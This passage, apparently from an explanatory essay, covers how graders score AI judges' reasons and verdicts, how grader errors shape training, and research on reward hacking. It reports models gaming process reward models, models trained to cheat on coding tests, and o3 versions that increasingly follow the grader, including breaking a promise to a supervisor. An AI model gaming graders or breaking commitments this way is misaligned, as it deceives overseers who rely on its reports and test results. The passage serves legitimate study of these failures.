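To score reasons on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert comparisons of AI answers. They had GPT-5 break the experts' comments into separate points, three to seven per example. The model under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five. Another language model then scores each reason from 0 to 1 on how fully it makes each of the experts' points. Vague reasons score 0.

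Each reason can count towards only one expert point. A program finds the pairing of reasons and points with the highest total, then calculates

score for reasons = highest total / number of expert points.

Suppose a model judging the advertisements gives the reason "A is too long and never names Tips". This reason covers two of the experts' points but can count for only one, so the score is 1/4, or 25%. If the model adds a less complete reason about length, worth 0.75, the program can match it to the length point and match the first reason to the name point. The score is then 1.75/4, or about 44%.

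The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 40%. o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term researchers normally use for a model that behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. o3-mini's shallow reasons are not evidence that it was hiding anything.

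Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested whether a judge with poor reasons can still be useful if its verdicts are good enough. They used two judges to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Both judges chose the preferred answer in 74–75% of the HelpSteer3 examples. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on other tests even though its reward also rose.

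The judges differed much more in their reasons. Among correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B's reasons failed to match a reference explanation 40% of the time, and RRM-32B's failed to match 59% of the time. The judges also differed in size and training, so the experiment can't establish that poor reasons caused the collapse. But it shows that two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects when developers use them to train a model.

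### Multiplying the two scores

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that depends on both parts of the judgment:

reward = score for reasons × score for verdict.

The verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The score for reasons is higher when the reasons that match expert points come early in the list. At each matching reason, the program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert points.

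For example, suppose the experts made four points, and the first, third and fourth reasons on a judge's list each match a different one. The score for reasons is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.60. If the matches were third, fourth and fifth on the list, it would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. Either list would earn 0 if the verdict were wrong. A right verdict with no matching reasons would also earn 0, which is harsher than *FAPO*'s reward for flawed positives.

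Both factors were necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

The larger judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models, when trained with the combined reward for verdicts and reasons. The same model trained only on verdicts scored 84.9% and 75.7%. Both tests score only the verdict, so grading the reasons during training also improved the model's verdicts.

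The judge's agreement with the experts' reasons rose from 25% before training to 37% with the combined reward, but fell to 21% with training on verdicts alone. Training on verdicts alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. The combined reward lowered that share to almost zero.

Some of the improvement in agreement may be specific to HelpSteer3, which supplied both the training and test examples. On creative-writing examples annotated by other people, agreement rose only from 24% to 25% with the combined reward, though it fell to 17% with training on verdicts alone. Training on verdicts alone does not always cause such a decline. Lai and colleagues found that it raised the share of correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40% to 47% for a 14-billion-parameter model but hardly changed it for an 8-billion-parameter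 one.

Wang and colleagues also used their judges to train another model. On a test of creative writing, it scored 69% when the judge had learned from both reasons and verdicts, and 62% when the judge had learned from verdicts alone. On a set of difficult prompts, it scored 21% and 19% respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

A developer can give less weight to the reasons by adding the scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, give a wrong verdict 0 and a right one 1 plus a bonus for its reasons, so a right verdict with useless reasons still earns 1. The bonus is proportional to

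2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of key points the judge makes correctly, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. With four key points, a judge that makes two and omits two gets 4/6, or about 0.67. One that makes two and misstates two gets 4/8, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues' score treats an omitted point and a misstated one alike.

Li and colleagues report that their method gets better results than Wang and colleagues' method, which needs human-written reasons for every training example. Because of that requirement, Wang and colleagues' method was trained on 12,000 examples in the comparison, while Li and colleagues' was trained on 60,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether adding is better than multiplying.

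### Good reasons missing from the list

All these scores are accurate only if the reference list contains the reasons that matter. A judge may have good reasons that the experts did not list, or that somebody removed from the list.

In another HelpSteer3 example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, had hypnotized him. Both responses talk about Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. The evaluators noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, which suggests that the user had mixed up two ministers. GPT-5 left this off the list as extraneous, so a judge that criticized both responses for missing the mix-up would get no credit for it.

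The advertisement example is also debatable. The user wrote only "count limit 100", which the experts took to mean characters. If the user meant words, response A was well within the limit, because its four slogans total about 65 words.

GPT-5 followed instructions to keep only specific faults, drop subjective comments, and ignore points on which the evaluators disagreed. This makes the lists easier to match, but it also removes the disputed points, where a judge's reasons may be most informative.

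During training, a true point that the experts missed can even lower the reward. If a judge's first three reasons match three of four expert points, the score for reasons is 0.75. If the judge puts an unlisted reason before them, the score falls to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.48, whether that reason is good or false.

This makes the top score of about 40% hard to interpret, because it would be a good result if two experts' reasons matched only half the time but a poor one if they nearly always matched.

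Lai and colleagues' standard may favor one of the models they tested. Gemini 3 Pro wrote their reference explanations, using human reviews where available, and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched. When they tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, only 5.6% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts had mismatched reasons, the lowest share of any model. Gemini 3 Pro may be the best judge, but it may also tend to agree with itself.

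An alternative is to check whether each reason is true and relevant, regardless of who proposed it. The second proof checker similarly checks whether a reported error exists. A program could count the characters in an advertisement, but it would have more difficulty determining whether hashtags make the advertisement worse.

### How a grader's mistakes change what training rewards

A grader of reasons will make mistakes whether it grades a judge or a model that solves problems. A simple model helps to show when the mistakes matter. Consider only right answers, and suppose the grader gives 1 point if it accepts the support and 0 if it rejects it. It catches flawed support with probability s and wrongly rejects sound support with probability f. Then

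- a right answer with sound support earns 1 − f on average
- a right answer with flawed support earns 1 − s on average
- the gap between them is (1 − f) − (1 − s) = s − f.

Outcome-only grading never rejects a right answer, so it rejects none with flawed support (s = 0) and none with sound support (f = 0), and the gap, s − f, is zero. A grader that catches 80% of flawed support and wrongly rejects 10% of sound support has a gap of 0.7. If training then teaches the model to write flawed support that the grader usually accepts, and s falls to 0.1 while f stays the same, the gap is zero again.

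| Grader | Average for sound support | Average for flawed support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| s = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| s = 0.1, f = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| s = 0.05, f = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

When s reaches 0.1, the grader no longer favours sound support. It is then worse than outcome-only grading, because it costs more and still withholds the reward from one right answer in ten. If s falls below 0.1, training starts to favour flawed support.

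The developer might not notice. Suppose the share of right answers with flawed support stays at half. The average reward for a right answer rises from 0.55 to 0.9 as s falls, even though the reasoning has not improved.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how such a gap affects reinforcement learning. They subtract the rate at which a checker accepts bad solutions from the rate at which it accepts good ones. This difference, called Youden's index, equals s − f in the model above. In their theory, good solutions become more common when the index is positive, and bad ones become more common when it is negative. At zero, training has no consistent direction. They tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

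According to this theory, a small positive gap eventually leads to the same result as a large one, only more slowly. This assumes that the grader's errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning. But errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop progress or make performance collapse, even if they are rare at first.

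A grader's catch rate can also fall without the model learning anything about the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests this happens because weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A developer who measures the catch rate only before training may therefore greatly overestimate it later. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

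Making the grader stricter does not necessarily help, because f may rise faster than s. Moshkov and colleagues' strictest rule for accepting Nemotron's proofs rejected so many correct ones that its gap was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.44 for their loosest rule. The loosest rule would therefore favour correct proofs more strongly if used as a reward.

### Training on step scores alone

In the model above, a separate check has already confirmed the answer, so good-looking reasons cannot earn a reward for a wrong answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model without that check. They used problems from the 2024 AIME competition and rewarded the model only with scores from a process reward model, which grades the steps. They did this twice, with different process reward models.

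Tiwari and colleagues summarise the result as scores above 0.9 out of 1 with accuracy below 4%. In one run, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. In the other run, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The experiment was small. The trained model had 1.5 billion parameters, the process reward models had 1.5 and 7 billion, and the problems came from a single year of one competition. The problems were very hard for a model of that size, so it might have found few right answers whatever reward it was trained on. But their difficulty does not explain the high scores, since a good step grader would have given low scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong.

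Step scores do not always fail like this. They worked well in Uesato and colleagues' school mathematics experiments, where the problems were much easier and the model had first learned from human solutions. Multiplying the step score by a check of the final answer, as Wang and colleagues do with verdicts, would have limited the damage in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The average reward could not have exceeded the accuracy, so it would have stayed below 0.04, making the failure obvious.

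### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

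To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred a compact, one-line way of writing loops in Python and that users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

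grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader prefers them − share of compact loops when users prefer them.

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, one that always followed users would score −100, and one that ignored both would score 0. The documents had to describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences, because if they had mentioned only the grader's preference, a model trying to help users might have treated it as the users' preference too.

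To test the method, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap was 86 points for a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The method worked less well on a model the researchers had trained to please users. By its measure, this model slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four sets of tasks.

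Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so they had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was clear on only some of the tasks.

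*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes another experiment, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
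|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before the researchers trained it on the documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that the grader would reward honesty. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

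These results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. They checked several other explanations for the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for it.

Reward-seeking makes a good record harder to interpret. A model may be reliable on questions it expects someone to grade and much less reliable on others, and an ordinary test measures only its reliability on the first kind. This is a version of the problem Conee and Feldman raised for reliabilism, because the model's reliability depends on how the tester describes the situation.

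The risk exists under both grading policies. With outcome-only grading, a model can learn to aim for whatever the answer check accepts. Redwood Research rewarded models for passing tests without grading their reasoning, and the models learned to cheat. With justification-sensitive grading, a model can also learn which kinds of reasons the grader rewards, which would lower s. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the two policies. Training copies of one model under each policy and comparing their grader gaps would show which policy encourages more reward-seeking.
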